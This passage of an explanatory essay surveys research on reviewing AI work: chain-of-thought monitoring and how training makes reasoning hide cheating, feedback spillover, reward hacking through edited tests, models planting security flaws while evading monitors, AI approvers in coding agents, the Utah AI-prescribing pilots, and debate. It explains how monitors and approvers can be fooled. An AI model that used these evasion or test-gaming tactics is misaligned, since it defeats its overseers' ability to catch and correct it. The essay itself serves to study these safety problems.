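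Their example is Bob, who does not want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. He rates the first time it does at −100, but he then becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each later time at +100. An AI that maximizes the total of Bob's ratings, each based on his views at the time, will therefore convert him if it has more than two steps. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time have a similar objective. Making the AI plan fewer steps ahead can remove this incentive but can also create incentives for other kinds of influence.

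One remedy is to rate everything by Bob's original preferences, so that the AI has no reason to convert him. But if Bob started as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, and each one either allowed influence that people would object to or was so cautious that in many situations the AI could only do nothing.

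We cannot tell from the mathematics which influence is acceptable, because the same numbers can also describe a change that people would welcome. If the hospital's AI explained the free-text allergy notes to the manager, the manager would judge later plans by a different and better standard. If it sent forty short plans in a row and none of them failed, the manager might come to see any long plan as badly written. Both changes would make some plans easier to approve.

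### When the reviewer is an AI

An AI reviewer can read all nine pages without getting tired, but it is often trained on people's judgments. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were confident, flattering or long. They also cite a case in which a reward model trained on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange led a language model to write longer and worse answers.

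A human panel's tastes may partly cancel out, but a single AI judge applies the same ones to every plan, so training reinforces them.

As a safeguard, Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove training conversations in which the chat model behaved harmfully. In the booking scenario, the chat model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It learned instead to talk users out of booking, which GPT-4o-mini often didn't flag as harmful.

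The judge was better at spotting open encouragement of drug use or violence. But it let some borderline conversations through, and training on them could still teach the chat model to produce clearly harmful answers. The researchers tried giving the judge more detailed instructions, using a five-point scale of harm, and training the model against the rejected conversations. None was clearly best in every scenario.

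An AI reviewer that checks whether each statement in a plan for the hospital is true would catch a false claim that all allergy records will transfer. It could still approve a plan that doesn't mention allergies.

### Training for answers that are easy to check

Developers can also use training to make an AI's work easier to review. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model only for correctness on school mathematics problems. It became accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to check. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task had similar trouble with answers from a model rewarded only for being right.

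The alternative is a game between a larger model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds and learns to tell them apart.
2. The prover trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it gets a high reward for a correct solution that convinces the verifier. In the sneaky role, it gets a high reward for an incorrect solution that convinces the verifier.

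In the basic design, a helpful prover always gets a higher reward for a correct solution than for an incorrect one, so how convincing a solution is matters only among equally correct solutions. Without this rule, RLHF on human approval can give a persuasive wrong answer a higher reward than a correct one that is poorly explained.

The game is designed to achieve two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover always gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept an incorrect solution. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties can hold, but real models only approximate these properties.

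Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although they had taken no part in the training and the prover had learned to write for a small AI. The helpful prover solved more problems than the model it started from, but fewer than the model trained only to be correct. The paper's term for this loss of accuracy is "legibility tax".

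The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and people got worse at judging its solutions. Developers can use these solutions to test reviewers, but the training has also produced a model that is better at misleading people. The verifier also receives only one solution at a time, so it lacks the help that opposing advocates might give it.

The method needs an answer key, which most hospital migrations lack, unlike school mathematics. Developers could make a partial key by using past migrations with known results or by planting faults in sound plans. An AI trained with this key might learn to put a warning about lost records where a manager with twenty minutes to review the plan would see it. But if the people who prepared the key didn't know about the free-text notes, they would have marked plans that lose those notes as safe, and the AI would learn to present such plans clearly and convincingly.

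## How judging the plan changes the written reasoning behind it

The third draft no longer mentioned the free-text allergy notes, so the hospital manager could not have learned about them from it. The manager might have learned about them by reading the AI's chain of thought, if it recorded that the notes would be lost and that a two-line summary had no room to mention this.

Reading a model's reasoning is most useful when its work is hard to check. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, point out that nobody can realistically review 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. But a model that is about to cheat on a coding task often says so in plain English, and a second model, called a monitor, can look for such statements. Researchers call reasoning monitorable if a reader can use it to detect misbehaviour.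 According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and final outputs.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect written reasoning to be useful on hard tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, argues that a language model has to use its written reasoning as working memory when a task is too difficult to do without it. A complicated scheme would then leave traces in the text, but something as simple as dropping one remark from a summary might not. Anthropic has also warned that a model's written reasoning is not guaranteed to match the process that produces its answer.

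### Penalizing what the monitor reads

Baker and colleagues studied a model of the same class as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini during its training. In each task, the model received a partly written program and had to make all the program's tests pass. It alternated between reasoning and actions such as viewing or editing files. A monitor, GPT-4o with a simple prompt, caught far more cheating when it read the model's reasoning along with its actions than when it saw only the actions. Twice during training, the model found a way to cheat that worked in nearly every task, and the researchers noticed and fixed the fault that allowed it.

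The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so the model lost reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. This model solved more tasks honestly than one trained without the penalty, and it cheated less. But the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. In one example, the reasoning reads like ordinary debugging until the model edits a test so that it can't fail. The monitor read only the reasoning, because the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of judging it. A monitor that also saw the edit would have been much more likely to catch this case.

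Training a model against a monitor can reduce cheating and still leave a reviewer accepting more dishonest solutions. Suppose a model cheats on 10 tasks out of 100, and its reasoning reveals the cheating on 9 of them. A reviewer who rejects those 9 accepts 91 solutions, one of them dishonest. Now suppose that training against the monitor reduces the cheating to 5 tasks, but the reasoning no longer reveals any of it. The reviewer accepts all 100 solutions, 5 of them dishonest. The developers also lose the evidence of which tasks to repair.

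Baker and colleagues advise developers not to apply strong optimization pressure to reasoning. They found that light pressure can make a model more capable and better behaved, but in practice it is hard to tell when the model has started to hide its intent. A company that doesn't want to show users the raw reasoning can have a separate model summarize it or clean it up. Others are more open to training on monitors, at least if they are strong and varied, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests.

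### Accidents in real training runs

Companies that intend to keep a model's written reasoning out of the reward have sometimes included it by mistake. This happened at Google in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses the run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

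Words connected with cheating became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of the model's shortcuts that were missing from its written reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, far less than the 61% drop in vocabulary. A developer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that training was reducing the cheating.

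Google then hid the reasoning from the process that set the reward, and in a comparable run the amount of talk about cheating stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the earlier decline, although the evidence comes from one small run and one comparison.

OpenAI has had similar accidents while training models it released. A new automated check found that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of the company's Instant and mini models. OpenAI investigated and gave evidence that the reasoning had not become harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organization, mostly agrees with the company's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review also lists three Anthropic models with the same problem: Mythos, Opus 4.6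 and Sonnet 4.6. So exposing reasoning to a grader doesn't always do visible damage. The effect presumably depends on what the grader rewards and how much of the training it influences.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* explains why such accidents matter even when nobody notices a change. Developers may miss ways a model games its tests, or mistake bad behaviour for an honest error because the reasoning looks innocent. If they use that reasoning as training examples for the next model, that model can inherit the habit. In a similar way, OpenAI's models passed on their habit of mentioning goblins to later models.

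### How a verdict on the answer reaches the reasoning

Even if the hospital's software company hides the reasoning from everyone who judges the plans, training can still change that reasoning. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) identify two mechanisms, which they call feedback spillover.

One way judging the plan can change the written reasoning is through generalization. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to leave something out of its answers may start leaving it out of everything it writes.

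The other mechanism follows from the training rule itself. Given a prompt x, the model first writes its reasoning z with probability π(z | x), and then its answer y with probability π(y | x, z). Policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, samples many pairs of z and y and changes the weights in the direction of the average of

R(y) ∇log π(z | x) + R(y) ∇log π(y | x, z).

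R(y) is the reward for the answer. Each ∇log π is the change in the weights that most quickly makes a piece of text more likely. Although the reward depends only on the answer, it multiplies both terms, so the left term reinforces whatever reasoning came before an answer that scored well.

Suppose half of the hospital AI's chains of thought discuss the allergy notes. The plan mentions the notes 80% of the time when the reasoning discusses them and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Plans that mention the notes are longer, so the manager approves only 40% of them, compared with 90% of the plans that don't mention the notes. Reasoning that discusses the notes therefore leads to approval 50% of the time (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9), and reasoning that doesn't leads to approval 85% of the time (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9). If approval earns a reward of 1, training makes the AI less likely to discuss the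 notes in its reasoning, even though the manager never reads that reasoning.

Drori and colleagues looked for spillover in three settings, using Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They rewarded the models for succeeding at the task and penalized certain content in the output. They also measured how much of that content appeared in the reasoning, but didn't use this measurement in the reward.

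In the first setting, a model solved a puzzle and submitted its answer to a checking program. The researchers had changed the correct answers at random, so the only reliable way to succeed was to open the program and read the stored answer. One version of the penalty applied to outputs containing the word "verifier", the prompt's name for the program. Another applied to outputs that, according to an AI judge, mentioned reading the program's code.

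In the second setting, a model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and the penalty applied to outputs that contained the derivative written out in full. In the third, a model answered questions whose correct answers were again random, but a hint in the prompt revealed each answer. The penalty was for mentioning the hint.

The researchers also tried two remedies. To stop generalization, they used one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer, so that the penalty could change the second model's behaviour without changing the first's. They call this method "mind & face", an idea from the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It doesn't stop the other mechanism, because the model that writes the reasoning still gets a higher reward when a favourable answer follows.

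Their other remedy, reward targeting, changes the training rule. If T is the reward for the task and C is the penalty on the output, the rule becomes

T ∇log π(z | x) + (T − C) ∇log π(y | x, z).

Training still rewards the reasoning for helping with the task, but no longer for leading to an answer that avoids the penalty. The table compares training with the penalty alone to training with the penalty and both remedies. The detection rate is how often the check found the penalized content in the reasoning. All figures are averages of ten runs.

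| Task and penalty | Reward, penalty alone | Detection rate, penalty alone | Reward, both remedies | Detection rate, both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, the word "verifier" | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | about 0.85 |
| Puzzle, AI judge | 0.45 | 0.06 | about 0.53 | about 0.21 |
| Polynomial, derivative in full | high | near 0 | about 1.0 | about 0.26 |
| Questions with hints | high | much lower than without the penalty | near 0 | similar to no penalty |

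In the puzzles, the model nearly always kept submitting the stored answer, so the drop in the detection rate meant that its reasoning had become less informative. With the AI judge, the detection rate was only 0.17 even without a penalty, so this check was already weak.

The polynomial result is harder to interpret. A reader objected that the penalized behaviour is writing out the full derivative, so if the derivative no longer appears in the reasoning, the behaviour has stopped. The researchers agreed that the model was not hiding anything. They count the result as evidence that a penalty on the output can greatly change how a model reasons.

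Short experiments may also understate the effect. In an early version of the puzzle experiment with an AI judge, the penalized models' success rate averaged 11 percentage points lower than the others'. But one penalized run that lasted four times as long reached 87%, compared with an average of 82.6% for the shorter penalized runs, and its reasoning hardly ever mentioned reading the checking program.

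The remedies fell short on the questions with hints. Together they preserved the mentions of the hint but reduced the reward almost to zero. Each one alone reduced the reward by less. Reward targeting also requires a reward that developers can split, but the hospital manager gives a single verdict. That verdict depends partly on whether the migration would work and partly on whether the plan is short enough to read, so the software company would not know which part of it to withhold from the reasoning.

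A penalty that isn't aimed at cheating can still make a model's written reasoning stop matching its behaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on openly available models that learned to cheat on their tasks. When the researchers added the commonly used KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from its original policy, the models still cheated, but their reasoning described sincere attempts to solve the tasks. One plausible explanation is that the penalty kept the wording of the reasoning close to the original while the reward changed what the models did.

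Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses when training favours breaking a safety rule. Suppose a violation earns an extra reward g, an imperfect monitor detects it with probability d, and detection brings a penalty c. If g is greater than d × c, training favours the violation. It can then also favour an AI that treats the rule as an obstacle to get around instead of as evidence of what people want. By a similar analysis, Baum argues that training can favour motivated reasoning even if no reward depends on the reasoning directly. If an argument that a rule doesn't apply tends to come before violations that increase reward, policy-gradient updates may reinforce that argument. Baum adds that further training can make the AI better at evading the monitor, which lowers d and increases the expected reward from violations.

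### When optimizing the reasoning does less harm

In some experiments, reasoning stayed readable under training pressure. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict the effect before training begins. They check whether the same honest reasoning could earn both the reward for the reasoning text and the reward for the final output.

The two rewards conflict if a model would lose reward by honestly describing the steps needed for a high-scoring output. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, for example, the model gained reward by cheating and lost it by writing about cheating. A reward for writing only in capital letters doesn't create this conflict, since the model can still describe its cheating in capitals. Other rewards improve both the text and the output. If a grader reliably rewards sound steps, the model has to reason soundly to earn the reward, which also improves its answers.

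The team tested these predictions by training models to track coin flips and to insert hidden flaws into code. Reasoning became much harder to monitor under conflicting rewards but could still be monitored under the others. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimize, which may explain why some earlier attempts to produce misleading reasoning failed. The framework assumes that the reasoning starts out transparent and contains the important steps. Feedback spillover is a separate danger because it can occur even when the text of the reasoning is not rewarded.

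A reward can conflict with readable reasoning even if it doesn't discourage honesty. In the coin task, a penalty for length led the model to use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence. The hospital manager could cause the same problem by asking for shorter reasoning to go with the shorter plan.

Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* tested how well a model can use its reasoning for a harmful purpose without triggering a monitor. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 to solve programming problems and plant a subtle security flaw in each solution. They trained three versions of the model to avoid detection, each against a different form of monitoring, and varied how much the models could reason.

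A monitor checked one version of the AI by looking only at its final code, without comments. This version discussed the flaws openly in its reasoning, and more reasoning generally led to more flaws that worked and escaped detection. The monitor for another version read both the reasoning and the code. That version learned to persuade its monitor that obvious flaws had innocent purposes, but the flaws would not have fooled a monitor that saw only the code. The reasoning could mislead the monitor that read it, just as a plan's summary can.

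The third version had to get past both monitors, and extra reasoning gave it no advantage. This is encouraging because the researchers had deliberately helped the model, first training it on examples of inconspicuous reasoning and then testing it against the same monitors they had used in training. Anthropic also cites a study in which models' success rate on honest tasks fell from 66.6% to 37.6% when they had to reason in a form that monitors could not read.

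But the experiment used several orders of magnitude less computing power than it takes to train a commercial model, and it covered only a few models. Anthropic's researchers therefore don't consider it significant evidence against the industry's practice of keeping reasoning monitors out of training.

These findings are compatible with feedback spillover, because the tasks differ in how much reasoning they need. Planting a subtle flaw in a program takes careful thought, but copying an answer from a file or a hint takes very little. Drori and colleagues note that their models left out reasoning they didn't need to write down. Leaving the allergy notes out of a summary is closer to copying a hint, so the hospital could not rely on the task's difficulty to keep the reasoning informative.

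Evidence on how task difficulty affects monitorability is mixed. The FAR.AI talk cites research in which reasoning became more faithful as tasks got harder, but *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports lower monitorability on harder test questions. It also finds that ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can make reasoning more monitorable, but much less so when the training problems are hard. The score for mathematics was 0.45 after training on easy problems and 0.06 after training on hard ones. The paper suggests that models find too few correct solutions to hard problems to learn much from the reward.

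Developers may also be able to train models to be more monitorable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) studies this, including attempts to restore monitorability in models that earlier training had pushed to compress their reasoning or to satisfy a monitor.

A model that can't control what its reasoning looks like would have trouble hiding anything in it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents this inability as reassuring for safety. But the degree of control varies between models. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark that measures such control did not yet exist.

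## Plan approval in deployed agents

If the hospital's AI carries out the migration as well as planning it, the manager has its actions and results to review as well as its plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can present a plan for approval before it changes anything and ask permission for single actions while it works. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent's earlier default setting required approval for every file change and every shell command, which is an instruction to the computer's operating system. Users can also review the result afterwards. Programmers often do this through a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues check before adding it to the shared program.

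The later a rejection comes, the harder it is to recover. If the manager rejects the plan, the AI writes another. If the manager rejects a command halfway through the migration, the old system may already be off. If the manager finds the missing allergies only in the finished copy, the hospital has to repair the records or go back to the old system.

### Revision within a conversation

None of these verdicts changes the model's weights. Suppose the AI has written t drafts, d₁ to dₜ, and the manager has answered them with comments c₁ to cₜ. The next draft comes from

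π(dₜ₊₁ | x, d₁, c₁, …, dₜ, cₜ),

where x is the original task and π is the same policy as at the start. The request for a shorter plan is still there when the AI writes a fifth draft, even if the manager has since moved on to staffing. The rejected drafts are still there too, so the model can compare what failed with what passed.

A new conversation starts without this history, but permissions can carry over. Claude Code users can save rules that approve classes of commands in advance. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026. Some of these rules allow practically any command.

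Two research groups, whose lead authors are different people named Pan, found in 2024 that revision inside a conversation can lead to reward hacking without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 improve 23 human-written college application essays. One copy of the model, the judge, scored an essay from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggested improvements. Another copy, the author, then rewrote the essay, and the two repeated this five times. The researchers also hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to score the essays by the same rubric, three per version.

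The judge and the people gave the original essays similar scores. Over successive rewrites, the judge's scores climbed well above the human ones and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both the judge's and the human scores for grammar and punctuation kept rising. The human scores for depth, detail and style stopped rising after the first rewrite or fell. When GPT-4 did both the rewriting and the judging, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores eventually rose as well.

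Another copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. So the model could judge these essays reasonably well, but taking part in the revision made it worse at judging them. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could see. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when both saw the same rounds, and it was wider when both saw three rounds instead of one. When one saw more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They suspect that an author and judge built on one model misread the rubric in similar ways, and that a shared history pushes them toward the same misreading. The sample is small and both models are old, but the result suggests that showing any AI reviewer each draft in a fresh conversation would be an easy precaution.

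In the other 2024 study, led by Alexander Pan, a model repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement from simulated readers. Engagement went up, but the tweets also became more toxic. This harm was a side effect outside the stated goal, whereas the essay judge misjudged the qualities it was scoring. A migration plan would resemble the tweets if each draft really did shorten the shutdown but also lost more of the free-text notes.

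Revision often helps. Pan and colleagues cite work in which models substantially improved their own programs by revising them, but also studies in which models were much less useful as critics of their own reasoning or planning. A likely reason is that a program can be run, and any error messages provide feedback that doesn't depend on the author's or the judge's opinion. A migration plan can be only partly tested this way. The AI can run a trial copy and count the records, but a matching count wouldn't reveal the lost allergies unless someone had thought to count those too.

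### How closely people look

Users approve nearly all of an agent's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of them, and in August 2026 the company reported 97%. However, the same users reject 39% of plans.

An agent can adapt only to verdicts that carry information. Verdicts on plans go against the agent 39% of the time and carry nearly a full bit each, while verdicts on commands go against it 3% of the time and carry about a fifth of a bit. People's preferences are therefore likely to shape an agent's plans far more than its individual commands. At the hospital, for example, the manager might argue over four drafts of the plan and then approve, without reading it, the command that wipes the old database.

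Attentive reviewers could still approve most requests, because most commands are harmless. To test attention, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 people for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 people, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work, and Anthropic had an interest in promoting a product that asks for fewer approvals. But low stakes don't explain why refusals declined during a session, because the stakes were just as low at the beginning.

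Users' approval habits also change with experience. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* describes an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions, in which people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* points out that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have switched from checking each step in advance to watching for trouble. This may be a better use of their attention, but it works only if the trouble is visible. For example, if an agent copies every database field correctly but leaves out the free-text notes, the person watching sees no reason to interrupt.

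Review of finished work has come under similar pressure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that decided in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly.

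The company's total number of pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so the steady revert rate may not mean that review had kept up.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

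Human review became thinner mainly because there were so many more changes to review. The total had tripled, so people still commented on more changes than before. They also scrutinized AI-written changes. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance.

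The revert rate is also a weak measure of quality. A fault counts only if somebody notices it and undoes the whole change, and a fault like the missing allergies might not surface for months. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss defects and outages, and that the changes labelled as AI-written may have been safer to begin with. They conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. GitHub's *The executive's guide* advises teams to keep AI-written changes small enough for people to review effectively, but this company's changes were getting larger.

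### Letting another AI approve

Anthropic responded to the approval figures with auto mode, in which a second AI approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a similar mode called Auto-review.

In the design Anthropic describes, the agent can read files and edit those in its own project without a check. A quick filter that leans toward blocking checks every other action. If the filter flags an action, the model examines it again, reasoning step by step before deciding. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the approver into a bad decision. In tests, an approver that received explanations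 and results was worse at catching agents that went beyond their instructions. The hospital could copy this by having a reviewer read the migration commands without the accompanying summary.

When the approver blocks something, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. Refusals therefore influence the agent's next attempt just as the manager's comments do. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system escalates to the user.

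In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers approved 800 of these. They refused only 6 commands that auto mode let through, so requiring both approvals would have blocked only 943. But these commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous. An earlier version of the approver missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to, for example because the user had approved something similar before. An approval can therefore weaken the review of later steps.

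Retries might make such misses more serious. If an agent kept rewording an equally dangerous command, and each version had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the approver's mistakes depend largely on what the user has said, and rewording the command doesn't change that. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all of his own code but checks each comment by hand when the agent reviews a colleague's code.

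An AI reviewer can also become lax if it expects good work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) predicts that a reviewer that overrates whoever wrote a draft will check less and miss more, and tests this with one AI model reviewing briefs that contained planted errors. The model corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line exposing the error, and the 16 errors that got through were all in reviews where it never looked. The paper also mentions research on AI code review in which removing misleading background information restored the reviewer's ability to find faults, but a warning about the information did not. This supports Anthropic's choice to withhold the agent's explanations instead of telling the approver to distrust them.

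### Reviewers that share the proposer's tastes

Withholding the explanations doesn't help if the reviewer favours the kind of work the proposer produces. Pan and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which language models ranked AI-written answers above human ones more often than human judges did. Another study, though, found only limited evidence that models favour their own answers in particular.

The research group Epoch AI has since seen this preference in professional work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to people. Hong (2026) followed this up in November with *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models, including the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities.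 None met the standard, and the models preferred their own output to better human work.

The harm also depends on which plans the reviewer is comparing. Suppose an AI reviewer adds a bonus b to the score of any plan written in its own style. If all the plans come from the reviewer's own model, they all get the bonus and the ranking stays the same. But a plan by the hospital's pharmacist would have to be better than the AI's by more than b to win. If the bonus grows as a plan becomes more typical of the model, revision adds another problem, because each round can raise the score by making the plan more typical. This may partly explain what happened to the essays. At the hospital, the pharmacist might add a clumsily written paragraph about free-text allergy notes, and an AI reviewer might ask for it to be cut because of its style.

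Using a reviewer from another company could reduce the shared taste, but perhaps not by much if both models learned from similar human ratings.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A medical pilot in Utah reduces human review in stages. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began offering adults in the state AI-written first prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI uses facial images and structured clinical data, and can choose only from preapproved treatments. It does not handle severe acne or prescribe oral medicines. Because the AI cannot invent a treatment, it has far less room to please a reviewer than it would with a free-form plan.

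The stages are broadly clear, but ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company's own announcement, gives different details.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | ABC News |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | A physician approves every prescription before it goes out | Two physicians independently approve every prescription |
| Up to 500 patients | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews the decisions daily | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
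| Later patients | A physician reviews a sample every week | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

If Nolla uses the verdicts to improve its system, each stage would provide different information. In the first stage, every prescription gets a verdict. The company reports that clinicians agree with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations, so a hundred approvals and rejections without explanations would provide little information, at most about 26 bits if no more than five are rejections. A physician who writes down a better treatment provides more. Independent reviews by two physicians would also show where doctors disagree, which could keep the system from learning one doctor's preferences as the right answer. But patients never receive the rejected prescriptions, so nobody finds out whether the physicians were right to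 reject them. A physician who agrees with 96 of 100 recommendations is also in much the same position as a programmer who approves 97 of 100 commands.

In the second stage, the patient already has the prescription when the physician reviews it. The system could therefore learn from the treatment's outcome as well as the physician's opinion. The outcome would be better evidence of quality, but it would arrive late because acne treatments usually take weeks to work. A physician who reviews the case the next day still judges only how reasonable the choice looks.

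By the third stage, physicians don't review most prescriptions. According to ABC News, they review every case the AI escalates and a random 10% of other cases without a side effect. If the AI decides when to escalate, and training penalizes it for disagreements with physicians, it could avoid penalties by escalating less often. Random sampling limits this because the AI can't know which cases a physician will read, but the sample can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 5 of them share a fault. A 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five in the first month and about an 80% chance by the end of the third, and the physician must still recognize the fault.

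To move from one stage to the next, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The numbers of patients limit what these targets can prove. If a serious event happens with probability q, the chance of seeing none among n patients is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ exp(−nq),

which drops below 5% once nq exceeds 3. *Counting the Bandages* uses this rule to decide when a reviewer may stop checking. A hundred patients without a serious event therefore rule out rates above about 3%, and 500 rule out rates above about 0.6%. The first hundred mostly test the AI and the physicians together, because the physicians would have stopped the worst prescriptions. The agreement target is looser still. If physicians agree with 95 prescriptions out of 100, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%.

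Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that physicians share with the AI, and training on their verdicts would make such mistakes more likely to persist. Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, has the same limitation. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agree with this AI as often as they agree with each other, and it generally errs on the side of caution. The state has since added outside validation of the reported data and removed one drug from the list.

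The consumer group Public Citizen, drawing on recent medical scholarship, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Continuous review may be weaker than it sounds, given how quickly Anthropic's testers stopped noticing dangerous commands. A physician who reads twenty sampled cases closely could learn more about the AI than one who clicks through two hundred. But patients outside the sample get no physician's check unless something visibly goes wrong, and patients in the sample get one only after they have the prescription.

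## Debate: when two AIs argue before the reviewer

A reviewer who can't check every part of a plan can ask a second AI to look for faults and let the first AI answer back. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two AIs answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each AI earns reward only by beating the other.

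At the hospital, an AI called Alice might claim that the two-line plan moves everything the doctors need. Its opponent, Bob, replies that some drug allergies appear only in free-text notes. Alice answers that staff also enter every allergy as a code. Bob then names a patient whose penicillin allergy appears only in a note. The manager opens that one record and sees that Bob is right. The manager had never heard of the notes, but Bob could win the debate by mentioning them.

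Debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to make a false story fit all the surrounding facts, while the opponent needs to find only one that it doesn't fit. If the claim holds, an AI that expects a capable opponent does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis to test by experiment. They also note that, unlike in a courtroom, neither AI has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer.

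### Answers the judge could not find alone

A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. Suppose Alice gives the number of primes below a billion. The judge can't count them, but Alice must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process until a single number remains, after about 30 splits. The judge tests whether that number is prime. Alice always loses with a false total if Bob is capable, so she should give the true one at the start.

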